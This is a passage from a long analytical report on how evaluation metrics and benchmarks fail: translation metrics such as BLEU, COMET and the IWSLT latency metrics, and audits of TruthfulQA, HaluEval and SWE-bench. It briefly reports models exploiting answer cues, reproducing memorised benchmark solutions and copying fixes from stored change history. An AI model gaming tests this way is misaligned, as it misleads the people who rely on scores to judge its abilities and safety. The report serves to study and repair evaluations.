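| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| COMETKiwi, largest version | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| MetricX-24, largest version | 0.023 | 0.064 |

The learned metrics performed close to chance. Ranking whole systems is easier because random errors cancel out over hundreds of texts. They don't cancel out when a developer picks the best of eight translations, which makes language-model judges attractive for that task. But as more developers use these judges to select translations, organisers can rely on them less to rank systems.

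Language-model judges may also favour their own output. Tencent's TransRubric, which scores the translations in *Hy-MT3*, averages the grades of a DeepSeek and a Qwen model. When the competing models could reason before answering, the same DeepSeek model had the highest average TransRubric score, 94.1. When OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model was the judge, the DeepSeek model came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. The instructions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate self-preference. But it shows how much the choice of judge can change the winner, even when no team has trained on that judge.

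### References made by editing machine output

The reference translations that WMT supplied in 2026 were edited from machine output. Editing is cheaper than translating from scratch, but it can bias a comparison in favour of the system that produced the first draft.

An editor who receives "It is raining hard" as a translation of the earlier French sentence about raining ropes has no reason to change it, so it becomes the reference. The system that wrote it matches the reference perfectly, while a system that wrote "It is pouring" scores much lower on chrF for an equally good translation. If the editor had started from the other system's output, the advantage would be reversed. Systems that learned from the chosen system's translations could also benefit.

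This bias shouldn't affect the official ranking directly, because the annotators compare each translation with the source. It affects metrics that need a reference, and it will affect developers who reuse the 2026 test set in later years.

The 2026 results show no sign of severe damage. chrF depends entirely on the wording of the reference, yet it ranked systems better than the learned metrics did. The results might still hide a bias towards one system. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and each system appears in only 19, so a metric could badly misplace one system and still order most pairs correctly. A direct test would need two references for the same texts, each edited from a different system's output. It would check whether each of those systems scores higher against the reference edited from its own translation. WMT could make such bias easier to find by publishing which system produced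 the draft for each reference.

### When the human translation is not the best

Writing references from scratch doesn't guarantee quality either. In 2024 the organisers used a GPT-4-based metric to check the translations they had ordered from agencies, and the Russian and Hindi translations scored worst. The Russian agency improved its translations, but the Hindi agency insisted that its own were flawless. Months later, human judges placed the Hindi reference in the third cluster, behind two groups of systems.

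The automatic check had found a fault in the human reference translation that its supplier denied. But it missed the Ukrainian reference, which also finished outside the top cluster. A metric can help organisers find references worth re-examining, but those it doesn't flag may still be faulty.

In 2024, human references were in the winning cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. In 2025, they were in it for only 6 of 15, so in the other nine pairs the judges reliably preferred at least one machine translation. The fall from 64% to 40% doesn't measure how fast machines improved, because the two years covered different languages and used different agencies. The results also don't mean that the systems beat the best human translators, because the human references were whatever the agencies delivered.

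The rank of a human translation also depends on how people judge it. In the English–Japanese test by Zouhar and colleagues, the professional translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three at a time. Its score rose from 75.5 to 81.3, a larger increase than for any system ranked near it. Perhaps annotators appreciate a careful translation more when they can compare it with others, but the test was too small to establish that.

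### Noise and cost in human ratings

Individual human ratings are noisy. In the same English–Japanese test, two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points out of 100 when translations were shown one at a time, and by 17 when three were shown together. When one annotator scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by about 10 points in both conditions.

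Tencent found similar disagreement when 10 professional annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. The company then asked experts to revise the scores and used the revised averages as a gold standard. When comparing pairs of translations of the same text, the annotators agreed with this standard on an average of only 54.7% of pairs, even though the standard came partly from their own scores. The best annotator agreed with it on 61.3%.

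TransRubric agreed with the standard 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. Its scores for the same translation also varied much less when Tencent repeated the test, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, since a metric that gives a translation with the wrong year the same high score every time has a standard deviation of zero. People also tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their scores are averaged, whereas an automatic judge repeats the same ones.

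This is why competitions need so many ratings. If annotators' errors were independent, averaging over 400 texts would reduce an error of 15.6 points to about 0.8. That would separate strong systems from weak ones, but not the two leading systems in the English–Japanese test, which were 0.6 points apart. Rating more texts would reduce random errors further, but it would not correct a preference the annotators shared, for example for fluent translations that leave something out.

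Annotation time adds up quickly. The average evaluation in the dynamic-sampling study's data covered 15 systems and 570 texts, or 8,550 judgements. At the speeds measured in the English–Japanese test, that would take about 185 hours for one language pair if annotators saw one translation at a time, and about 130 hours if they saw three at once. WMT had already saved money in 2024 by adopting ESA. Kocmi and colleagues report that ESA separated systems into 37% more clusters than the previous method, with half as many annotations.

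Better methods can't separate systems that are equally good. The best English–Spanish systems in 2024 produced nearly flawless translations, so the judges had little to distinguish them by. In 2025 the organisers therefore used a model to find texts likely to be hard to translate, and checked the selected texts by hand. This made the human ratings more informative, but it also meant that an automatic model partly determined which weaknesses the judges would see. A text that the model rates as easy, and so doesn't select, may still contain a name or number that a system gets wrong.

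## Dates, rules and paper surveys: how long faults lasted and who had reason to fix them

Human judges can correct a misleading ranking within months, but the metric behind it may stay in use for years. Two measures of this delay are detection lag, the time from a metric's introduction to the public report of its fault, and adoption lag, the time from a published repair to its official use. The dates come from competition rules and published papers, which also show who could change a metric and what they stood to gain or lose.

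### How long five metrics kept their faults

In the table below, a repair counts as officially used once it determines which systems qualify for a competition class or how they rank. The last column gives the first fault researchers reported in the repair or replacement (for COMET, in the metric itself). AL has two rows because researchers found two separate faults in it.

| Metric and fault | Introduced | Fault reported | Repair published | Repair used officially | Next fault reported |
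|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU: misranks systems of different kinds | 2002 | 2006 | 2020 (COMET) | By 2024 | 2022 |
| AL: counts no time for bursts of words | 2018 | 2019 | 2019 (DAL) | No | 2025 |
| AL: rewards long output | 2018, changed in 2020 | 2022 | 2022 (LAAL) | 2025 | 2025 |
| LAAL: counts a word written after the segment ends | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 (LongYAAL) | 2026 | 2026 |
| LongYAAL: rewards a system that stops early | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 (average over words) | Not yet | None yet |
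| COMET: barely penalises wrong numbers and names | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 (retraining, partly effective) | No | 2024 |

At first sight, faults in latency metrics took about three years to surface until LongYAAL, whose faults took nine months. The dates for LAAL and LongYAAL fit this pattern. Polák and colleagues posted their paper on tail words in September 2025, a little over three years after LAAL appeared. In June 2026, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues described LongYAAL's problem with systems that stop early.

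How long AL's fault with long output went unreported depends on the starting date. The first report came in April 2022, three and a half years after AL was introduced. But the serious form of the fault came from the 2020 change that set the ideal translator's pace by the reference translation, so the faulty formula was less than two years old at the time of the report. Cherry and Foster had reported AL's other fault within a year of the metric's introduction.

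The three-year figure for LAAL in one sense understates how long the fault lasted, because LAAL inherited its cut-off from AL. Latency scores had included the first tail word since 2018, nearly seven years before anyone measured the damage.

LongYAAL's short lag doesn't prove that researchers have become faster at finding faults. The table includes only faults that someone has already found, and LongYAAL was about fifteen months old in December 2026, so any fault in it that takes three years to find would still be missing. Competitors also began tuning their systems to LongYAAL within months of its publication, whereas AL was first used in a competition about two years after it was published. The long-output fault in AL and the tail-word fault in LAAL each surfaced about two years after the first competition that reported the metric.

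Adoption times varied more. LAAL appeared in official results after a year, but organizers didn't use it to decide who qualified until 2025, and then only in its long-form version, StreamLAAL. They used LongYAAL to set the limits at the next competition. COMET took about four years to become the primary metric of an IWSLT task. That understates how long the field kept a metric it knew to be faulty, because researchers had been proposing replacements for BLEU since the mid-2000s.

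Five metrics are too few to support a general rule about lags, especially since AL, LAAL and LongYAAL are versions of one formula and COMET appears both as a repair and as a faulty metric. All five were prominent enough to attract critics, and the table has no metrics that worked without trouble or that researchers abandoned before anyone tested them. Even the dates involve judgement, because researchers keep changing a repair after they publish it. For example, the first version of the paper on tail words set no threshold for its test of degenerate systems, but a revised version sets one at a gap of 20 percentage points between the expected and observed shares of words written in time.

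### IWSLT's latency rules from 2020 to 2026

IWSLT's rules for simultaneous speech-to-text translation changed as follows. The third column lists the metrics that decided whether a system qualified.

| Year | Audio | Qualifying metric | Also reported or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Pre-cut sentences | AL, three latency classes | AP, DAL |
| 2023 | Pre-cut sentences | AL, limit of 2 s | AP, LAAL, DAL, ATD |
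| 2024 | Pre-cut sentences | AL, limit of 2 s | LAAL, DAL, ATD |
| 2025 | Continuous | StreamLAAL, two classes | AL, LAAL, ATD |
| 2026 | Continuous | LongYAAL, limits of 2 s and 4 s | |

For English–German in 2022, IWSLT capped AL at one second for the low-latency class and two seconds for the medium class. The organisers had chosen these limits by studying how their own baseline systems traded quality for speed. They ranked the entries within each class by BLEU.

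AL remained the qualifying metric for two more competitions after researchers published the correction for long output. In 2024, the organisers kept the previous year's settings and reported LAAL, DAL and ATD without using them for the ranking (Ahmad, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign*). Teams had to meet the AL limit on a public test set, so they could adjust their systems to it before submitting.

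The change in 2025 came with the move to continuous audio. IWSLT's announcement still listed AL, LAAL and ATD, which all work on single sentences, but the teams used StreamLAAL. *CMU’s IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation System* (2025) reports low-latency entries at 2 seconds for German and 2.5 seconds for Chinese. *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models* (2025), Charles University's system paper, describes a low class at 2 seconds and a high class at 4 to 5 seconds.

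Reporting several metrics gave everyone a chance to notice faults. DAL appeared beside AL from the start, and it counts every word, so a system whose AL benefited from bursts or surplus words would usually have a much higher DAL. Polák and colleagues report that one English–German system had an AL of 1.9 seconds, an ATD of 2.5 and a DAL of 3.8 on the 2023 test set. Its true latency was 1.5 seconds, but that covers only the words written before each segment ended, and the system left far more of its translation until afterwards than its speed implied.

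The rules didn't cover cases where the metrics disagreed. A team with a good AL and a poor DAL still qualified, and readers could cite whichever figure they preferred. The conflicting rankings of 2023 eventually prompted the study that explained them, but it appeared two years later. A simple rule, such as inspecting the logs of any entry whose DAL was twice its AL, could have started that work earlier.

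### BLEU after two decades

Outside competitions, researchers choose their own metrics, and for a long time nearly all chose BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Nearly 99% reported BLEU, and about three quarters used no other automatic metric. Researchers had meanwhile proposed at least 108 metrics that they presented as better than BLEU, but hardly any came into wide use.

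Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) gave *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* a subtitle that begins "Stop Using BLEU". They had found that learned metrics agreed better with expert ratings and were more reliable across different kinds of text.

Some competitions followed this advice sooner than others. In 2024, IWSLT's offline translation task, which has no time limit, used COMET as its primary metric, but the simultaneous task still ranked entries by BLEU. By 2026, the simultaneous task's primary metric was xCOMET, according to Sharipov Ortega and Macháček, who used BLEU and chrF for early development and xCOMET only to choose their final systems. That year, IWSLT's African & Celtic ST track kept BLEU as the official metric for translation into English and provided MetricX only for analysis.

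Researchers sometimes have good reason to keep using BLEU. In the SSA-MTE tests on African languages, most metrics correlated weakly with human ratings. In 2026, chrF, which also compares wording, ranked WMT's systems better than three learned metrics did. The 2022 advice to stop using BLEU was based on systems whose developers had optimized less for learned metrics.

In IWSLT's 2024 offline task, where the replacement metric COMET was official, the top English–German system differed between BLEU, COMET and human ratings. The Chinese company NetEase had the best BLEU score on three of the four test sets, while Carnegie Mellon University had the best COMET score on all four. Human judges put an entry from Huawei first overall, and no system was significantly better than Huawei's in their ratings. Carnegie Mellon had used MBR decoding with COMET, so metric interference may have raised its score,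 although Ahmad and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The organisers called human evaluation essential even though it had confirmed the automatic rankings the year before. According to its 2026 page, IWSLT's *Offline ST track* still ranks entries by COMET and adds a human evaluation of each team's best entry.

Simultaneous interpreters try to follow the speaker's word order so that they don't have to wait for the end of a sentence. *Simul-COMET*, by Doi, Makinae and colleagues, reports that COMET tends to give higher scores to translations that rearrange the sentence, because its training data came from offline translation. xCOMET also learned from ratings of ordinary translations, so it may have the same bias. A competition that ranks by xCOMET could then penalise systems for following the speaker's word order, even though this makes them faster.

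### Why researchers keep an old metric

Comparability is probably the strongest reason to keep using an old metric. A researcher who reports only a new one can't compare the result with ten years of published scores. But using the same metric doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Marie and colleagues found that papers increasingly copied scores from earlier work without checking that both systems had used the same data or that the scores were comparable.

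Computing requirements also matter. BLEU needs only a reference translation and a few seconds on an ordinary computer, while xCOMET runs a large neural model for every sentence.

Reviewers' expectations are harder to document because most reviews are confidential. About three quarters of the papers in the survey passed peer review with BLEU as their only automatic metric, which suggests indirectly that reviewers didn't demand a better one. An author who added one took on extra work and, if the new metric contradicted BLEU, had to explain why.

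The offline task still divides translations with mWERSegmenter, the 2005 program that distorted latency scores but worked well for quality scores. The task's organisers would gain almost nothing by switching because they don't measure latency.

Researchers get more academic credit for proposing a metric than for maintaining one. Two groups published the correction for long output in 2022. Polák, Ngoc and colleagues included it in a paper about their competition system, while Papi and colleagues devoted a paper to it and named it LAAL. Machine Translate's *Automatic Simultaneous Translation 2022*, a workshop programme, lists the LAAL paper as the only research paper in the opening session. The 2024 IWSLT report credits both groups, so Polák, Ngoc and colleagues did not lose credit for the correction by publishing it less visibly.

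In the revised paper on LongYAAL, the metric was statistically tied with LAAL and DAL when all three used SoftSegmenter, and it was slightly behind them on pairs whose true latencies differed by 250 to 600 ms. Polák and colleagues still recommend LongYAAL because it counts every word without altering any delays, which they think may help it work on other test sets. That is a reasonable argument for the new formula, but the measured improvement came from the new segmenter.

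### Organisers with their own metrics and systems

Few people work on simultaneous translation, so the same people act as organisers, competitors and inventors of metrics. Three of the five organisers listed for 2025 had helped invent one of that year's listed latency metrics. Katsuhito Sudoh, the chair, had worked on ATD, and Sara Papi and Peter Polák had each worked on LAAL. In 2026 Polák was one of the two chairs of IWSLT's *Simultaneous ST track*, which adopted LongYAAL.

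An organiser who has invented a metric understands its weaknesses and has working software for it, which probably helps to explain why LongYAAL became official so quickly. But official use also brings the inventor citations and influence, and gives the inventor less reason to look for another metric that works equally well. The 2025 list dropped DAL and kept ATD. Later that year, Polák and colleagues found that DAL ranked systems more accurately than ATD, but nobody had made that comparison when the organisers drew up the list. The organisers also had good reason to want a measure of how long a translation takes to deliver, which ATD provides.

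The other chair in 2026, Siqi Ouyang, was one of three researchers who reported in June that SoftSegmenter often misplaced sentence boundaries. An organiser with access to the official tools is well placed to find such a fault. Ouyang and colleagues were also presenting their own evaluation method, built around the rival segmenter SEGALE, so they too gained from the comparison. When chairs have a stake in different tools, each has a reason to examine the other's.

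Some organisers also build systems. In 2024, Charles University helped to create the new Czech–English task, whose test set came from mock conferences in its interpreting course. It also provided the organisers' benchmark system, which ranked first. The benchmark gave the teams a strong result to compare with. It did worse than their systems when it translated each segment separately, but better when it was also given one or two of its previous translations.

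The comparison wasn't entirely equal. Each team could submit only one system per language direction, while the organisers reported their benchmark with different amounts of context and ranked the version with two segments. They also ran it on different hardware, so nobody could compare its computing time with the others'. They clearly labelled the benchmark as their own, so readers can discount the result.

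In 2025 Polák helped organise the competition and also built Charles University's entry, SimulStreaming, with Dominik Macháček. Sharipov Ortega and Macháček call it the top-performing system of that year, though Macháček helped build it. Other researchers benefited because the code was public. Macháček's 2026 team built on SimulStreaming and also used it as a baseline.

Organising an evaluation doesn't guarantee a good result in it. Papi co-wrote the 2024 report and led the paper on the entry from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute. That entry came last in three of its four language directions. But a single result can't rule out bias in less visible choices, such as the test data or the latency limit.

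Evaluation software creates a smaller conflict of interest. For scores that include computing time, the 2026 organisers required Simulstream, a toolkit that Papi had helped to write. Requiring one toolkit makes the measurements consistent, but it also saves work for teams that already use it. Sharipov Ortega and Macháček had to move their system from SimulStreaming to Simulstream.

Competitors have mixed motives too when they report a fault. The changes that Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues made to LongYAAL lowered the measured latency of their own low-latency entries by 0.2 to 0.5 seconds in every language direction. They published the official scores alongside and checked the changed formula against true latency, which helps answer any suspicion that they chose the formula to flatter their system. In 2022, Polák, Ngoc and colleagues had published a correction that made their own system look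 slower. A correction that favors the people proposing it deserves a closer check than one that doesn't, but the calculation has to be sound in either case.

### What competitions make possible

A competition gives researchers results on shared data. Pauses, sentence lengths and word order all affect latency, so researchers can compare systems fairly only if the systems have translated the same recordings into the same language. This is rarely true of systems scored in separate papers.

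It also pays for human judgements that can change how teams build systems. In 2025, the entry from Iranzo-Sánchez's group was much faster than the winner but translated less well, and the judges clearly preferred the winner. In 2026 the group therefore chose a more cautious rule for deciding when a translation was stable enough to show, although a looser rule would have saved 0.3 to 1 second.

Stored outputs let researchers answer questions that nobody had thought of during the competition. Polák and colleagues used the records of earlier competitions to calculate a new metric for old systems in 2025, and Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues used such records to show that averages hid extreme delays.

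These records are useful only if they are complete and outsiders can get them. Polák and colleagues had to exclude logs with missing segments or delays that didn't match the translations. The Valencia researchers thank two organisers for giving them the previous year's logs, so access may depend on knowing whom to ask. Confidentiality can also prevent reuse, and it kept the organisers from releasing the Czech recordings from 2024.

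How teams submit their work affects what is left to study. In 2024 the organisers ran every team's software themselves, which they described as time-consuming. In 2025 they also accepted logs, which saved labour and produced the records that later researchers need. But the organisers couldn't directly compare the computing times of systems run on different machines, and they had to trust that a log accurately recorded what the system had done.

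Organisers can change a rule for everyone at once, which the inventors of 108 alternatives to BLEU could not do. *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 teams across all the tasks, up from 18 the year before. When the simultaneous task moved to continuous audio, its entrants had to build systems for it, whatever their earlier papers had used. The chairs of the 2026 task surveyed prospective participants on their preferences before publishing the details, which gave the people bound by the rules some influence over them.

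IWSLT now also has a competition for metrics, the *Speech Translation Metrics track*. It checks how well a metric picks the best translation of a given source and how well it ranks whole systems. The first test matters to developers who use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and the second to organisers. The organisers publish their scripts, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Because of the same authority, a metric's errors affect every entrant. LongYAAL orders two systems correctly 90% of the time when they differ by about 260 ms, and almost always when they differ by about 440 ms. The 2026 rules set the limit for the low-latency class at 2,000 ms, and Sharipov Ortega and Macháček's best Czech–English setting met it by 3 ms. A system at 2,050 ms would have missed that class, even though a gap that small in LongYAAL doesn't reliably show which of the two is faster. Organisers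 could keep the limit and publish LongYAAL's margin of error beside it, so that readers don't mistake a near miss for a real difference in speed.

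## Audits of AI benchmarks and safety tests: how comparable faults came to light

Competition organisers can change a metric for every entrant at once. Most AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have nobody with that authority. Anyone can download one, run it in a new way and publish the score, so a repair depends on someone auditing the benchmark and on its users accepting the result. These are the main cases outside translation:

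| Benchmark | Subject | Introduced | Fault reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several options | Safety | 2021 | January 2025 | Outside researchers |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Safety | January 2025 | July 2025 | Outside researchers |
| HaluEval | Safety | 2023 | 2025 | Outside researchers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Capability | August 2024 | February 2026 | OpenAI, its creator |
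| SWE-Bench Pro | Capability | 2025 | February 2026 | An outside user |
| KernelBench | Capability | 2024 | 2025 | Users and its creators |
| Chatbot Arena | Capability | 2023 | 2025 | Outside researchers |

The delays range from about six months to more than three years, much like those for latency metrics. Some dates give the auditors too much credit, since programmers had complained about SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI audited it.

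Capability scores can also affect safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), tracking coding ability is part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. For that purpose, an underestimate can do more harm than an overestimate, because it can hide an ability that requires safeguards.

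### Choosing the true answer without reading the question

*TruthfulQA* (2021) presented a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Models were meant to answer in their own words, and a version of GPT-3 trained to judge the answers agreed with human judges 90–96% of the time on models it had not seen in training. Many later papers used the benchmark's multiple-choice version, which needs no judge.

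More than three years later, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a test-taker could answer most of the multiple-choice version correctly by using two rules. Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, did the work with Mark Kurzeja during a project at Google DeepMind. One rule discards options that imply each other, because only one option can be correct. For example, a question about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" offers both smoking weed and smoking marijuana, so both must be wrong. The other rule picks the option that differs most from the rest.

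Turner worked through 256 questions by hand and estimated that the two rules together would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. He later noted that a labelling error had made the estimate slightly too high. A program that used Google's Gemini model to apply the rules, without showing it the questions, scored 66.6%.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) traced the fault to a change in how people used the benchmark. Its creators had written many paraphrases of each wrong answer so that a judge could recognise it however a model phrased it. In their multiple-choice version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others. Later users showed the model all the options together, which let it compare them.

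Evans and Lin, who had helped create TruthfulQA, had read a draft of Turner's post and published a repaired version of the benchmark the day before the post appeared on the Alignment Forum. Each question in the new version has one true answer and one false one, so there are no paraphrases to eliminate.

They also argued that earlier results were probably valid. If models had been exploiting the extra options, capable models should have scored higher with several options than with two, but nearly all did better with two. This check can detect only heavy exploitation, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It scores 68% with five options and 80% with two. If the odd-one-out rule doubles its success on the questions it doesn't know, from 20% to 40%, its five-option score rises by eight points to 76%. That is still below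 80%, so the comparison would not reveal the exploit.

### Cues in the repaired version

In July 2025, six months after the repair, Chandak, Goel and colleagues reported in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that the two-option version also leaked its answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on part of the repaired TruthfulQA to pick the correct answer without seeing the question, then tested it on the rest. It was right 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

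Some of that 83% may reflect legitimate knowledge. A model that has learned that chewing gum does not stay in the stomach for seven years can reject that answer without reading the question. Testing a trained language model without the question therefore can't distinguish a fault in the benchmark from the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

A September 2026 audit avoided this problem by using a classifier that knows nothing about the world. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer with six numbers:

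- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

They gave these numbers to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns one weight per feature, and tested it on pairs it had not seen. It correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Negation provided most of the signal. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

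According to the same page, 68.9% is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard. This doesn't show that any of those models used the cues, because the classifier learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers, while the leaderboard scores models that answered the questions.

The researchers then applied the six features to 13 other benchmarks. They compared the benchmarks by the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

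| Benchmark | What it tests | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Detecting invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Detecting invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Rejecting misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.641 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.509 |

The three worst results in the table are all for tests of truthfulness or hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. In HaluEval QA, invented answers average 11.2 words and correct ones average 2.3. Turner's group had found that labeling every answer longer than 27 characters as invented is right 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for GPT-3.5.

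The fault also spread through reuse. HaluBench, a later benchmark, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. The six features reach an AUC of 0.971 on those examples. Anyone who checked a HaluEval result against HaluBench would have relied largely on the same faulty data.

### Cleaning a benchmark with the probe that exposed it

Namjoo and colleagues repaired TruthfulQA by removing the pairs that contribute most to the cues. Their program, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score:

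score = the sum, over features that favour the true answer in the usual direction, of (feature's weight × size of the difference)

Suppose the classifier gives negation a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.1, ignoring signs. True answers in the benchmark usually have more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer has more negations than the false one by 1.5 standard deviations, but it is shorter. The pair's score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and length adds nothing because the true answer is usually the longer one. The program removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is at most 0.53. It then restores any pair it can without raising the AUC above 0.53.

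The cleaned version keeps 476 of the 790 pairs and has an AUC of 0.528. It ranks 14 open models much as the full benchmark does, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size.

To check whether the cues matter in practice, the researchers made a new test of 131 questions that reverses them, so the false answers are hedged and open with negations. They trained classifiers on top of nine language models, once on the full TruthfulQA and once on the cleaned version. Guessing would score 50% on the new test.

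| Language model | Trained on full TruthfulQA | Trained on cleaned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% |

Five of the nine improved significantly. Llama's classifier, trained on the full benchmark, chose the false answer almost three times out of four, so it had learned the cues better than it had learned to recognize true answers. After training on the cleaned version, it still did slightly worse than chance. These classifiers were trained on TruthfulQA itself, so the experiment shows the risk of using the benchmark as training data. It gives less evidence about models that are only tested on it.

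The AUC of 0.528 also needs an independent check, because it comes from the same six features that decided which pairs to remove. Evaluating a translation with the metric that selected it has the same weakness. In an earlier case, other researchers had cleaned HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to reduce the number of questions a model could answer from the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their stronger classifier on the cleaned version, GoldenSwag, it scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original.

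Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their audit uses only the answers, so it misses cues that depend on the question and answer together. It also can't show whether a model has memorised the benchmark, which is public. Negation can be a fair clue, since the truthful response to a misconception is often "no", and removing pairs with this clue may remove some of what TruthfulQA was designed to test.

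Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options and having the model answer in its own words. A second model then judges whether the response means the same as a reference answer. They tested this on mathematics problems, where software can verify the answers, and measured each method's agreement with the verified results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A judge model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26. Free answers remove the cues in the options but bring back reference answers and an automatic judge, and a developer who trained on that judge could exploit its errors. For TruthfulQA, the change would largely restore its original 2021 design.

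### Coding tests that rejected correct programs

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix faults and add features in real open-source software. The model receives a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released it to repair the original SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes rejected correct changes. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

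For its 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One set of tests failed any program without a function named "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned.
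- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark because the sample was not random. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. Because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 tended to fail, the audit was also poorly suited to finding tests so lenient that wrong programs pass.

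OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. The benchmark's problems and solutions come from public projects, and many developers train their models on public code. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for 15 turns, varying its approach, while another model judged how much they revealed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some problems or solutions. Given little more than a problem's identifier, Gemini reproduced the description and the exact change to the code.

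Strict tests and leaked answers make each other worse. Tests that required details missing from the problem description at first lowered every model's score, but they later gave an advantage to models that had seen the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

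Such questioning can prove that a model has seen an answer, but a model may have learned from an answer without revealing it. The audit also doesn't estimate how many points each model gained. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but it published examples that anyone can check, and the evidence of leaked answers counted against its own model too.

### The replacement had similar faults

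OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems from the new benchmark, analysed with Claude's help. The most common fault was lenient tests. One problem required a new way to register without an email address, but the tests supplied an address every time, so they never checked this feature. Another problem's tests would fail a correct program, because the original programmers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and the benchmark had copied their mistaken tests.

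A reader commented that they had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15–24% of the problems unsolvable. They had reported this to the maintainers and received no reply.

Later in 2026, OpenAI ran its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

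| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Main fault is lenient tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults in those tasks would add to the total. The agents also missed many of the lenient tests that the engineers found.

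The pass rate suggests that something was wrong. Besides the tasks with lenient tests, 23–25% of the benchmark was broken in other ways. If all the tasks in that 23–25% had been unsolvable, no model could have scored above about 77%, yet the best scored 80.3%. Some models must have met requirements that the task descriptions omitted or misstated, by luck, by good guesses about the programmers' habits or by remembering the solution.

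No one can tell which of these happened by reading the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark over a different fault, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored change history. This copying shows up in records of what a model did, just as competition logs showed that some translation systems waited for the speaker to finish.

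OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of adapting old changes to public code, and has not named another public benchmark as the replacement. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, requirements that the tests assume but don't state, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could compare the two scores to see how much a ranking depends on doubtful tasks, but only where an audit has found the faults.

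### Speed that the clock did not measure

KernelBench asks models to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). If the new program's output matches the original's, its score is:

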